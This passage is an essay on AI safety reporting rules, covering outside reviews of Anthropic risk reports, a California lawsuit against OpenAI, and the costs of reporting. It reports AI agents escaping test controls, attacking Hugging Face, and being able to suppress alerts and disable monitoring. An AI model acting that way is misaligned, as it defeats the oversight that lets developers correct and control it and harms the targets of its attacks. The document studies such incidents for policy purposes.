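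Preparing for a review seems to have uncovered at least one problem. Anthropic missed its models' January intrusion when it did its own search, and found it only after gathering records for METR.

Anthropic has also revised reports during outside reviews. METR reviewed two versions of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and another it received on March 3. METR (2026) expected the public report to change accordingly. The timing suggests the review prompted some of the changes, but Anthropic may have had other reasons.

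A report's wording can improve without its evidence improving. METR thought the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, even allowing for the changes METR expected. Mowshowitz made a related complaint on thezvi about the August report, writing that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

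Companies can also influence reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers kept their conclusions but made minor changes to the wording and methods in response to the company's comments.

In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The report helped fix a safeguard if staff found the gap while drafting it, but if they already knew about the gap, the report only told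 other people. Anthropic could settle this by publishing when staff found the gap.

Publishing a review can also lead a company to make new promises. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same day, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood and take new safety steps, according to ETV Bharat. He might have planned both before METR finished its review.

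The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has announced larger changes, including more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents. But OpenAI announced them after its models attacked Hugging Face, which gave it ample reason to act even if no law had required a report.

A company also has more reason to be accurate if it can be sued over false safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The lawsuit relies on general law rather than SB 53, and the state seeks any profits OpenAI made from the disputed practices, which could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the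 California State Assembly analysis.

OpenAI disputes the state's account, and the court has not yet decided whether the statements were misleading. It is too early to know whether the case will make other developers more careful or just make them say less.

### What reporting costs

The lawsuit shows why a developer might prefer to say less. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The next month it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The attorney general cited both findings against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

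A cautious lawyer might conclude that staff should investigate less, or discuss problems without writing them down. SB 53's good-faith exemption does not stop a prosecutor from quoting an accurate but damaging statement. Saying little is also risky, since the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all its incidents. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

There is no public evidence on whether AI developers have started to keep fewer records. They may instead be putting less into their legally binding documents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework contains no binding provisions on internal use, in a list that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). If that is right, the law's penalty for breaking a framework may have encouraged Anthropic to put some of its commitments in other documents.

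Publishing some details could also help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason to show those details only to outside reviewers.

Developers have published little about how much staff time their reports take. The SEC expected its mine-safety rule to cost companies little because they could copy the facts from MSHA, but an AI developer has to run its own tests and explain them. If 30 safety specialists each spent six weeks on a report twice a year, the company would lose the equivalent of about seven full-time specialists. That would be a small expense for a large developer, but a serious loss if those people would otherwise have been fixing safeguards.

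The mining study suggests that paperwork may be a small part of a reporting rule's total cost. Coal mines produced about 7% less per hour, probably because they worked more safely. AI developers might likewise have to release models later or run fewer experiments. Those sacrifices could be well worth making, but if a reporting rule takes up only staff time, it probably hasn't changed much else.

Developers may also focus on tests that will look good in a report. Mine owners had less opportunity to do this because inspectors decided what to check. The rule seems to have reduced injuries and unreported violations as well as the violations that owners had to report. Researchers could look for similarly broad improvements in AI by giving new models safety tests that developers do not publish or train for. If scores rose on the published tests but not on the others, the reports would be changing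 what developers measure more than how safe their models are.
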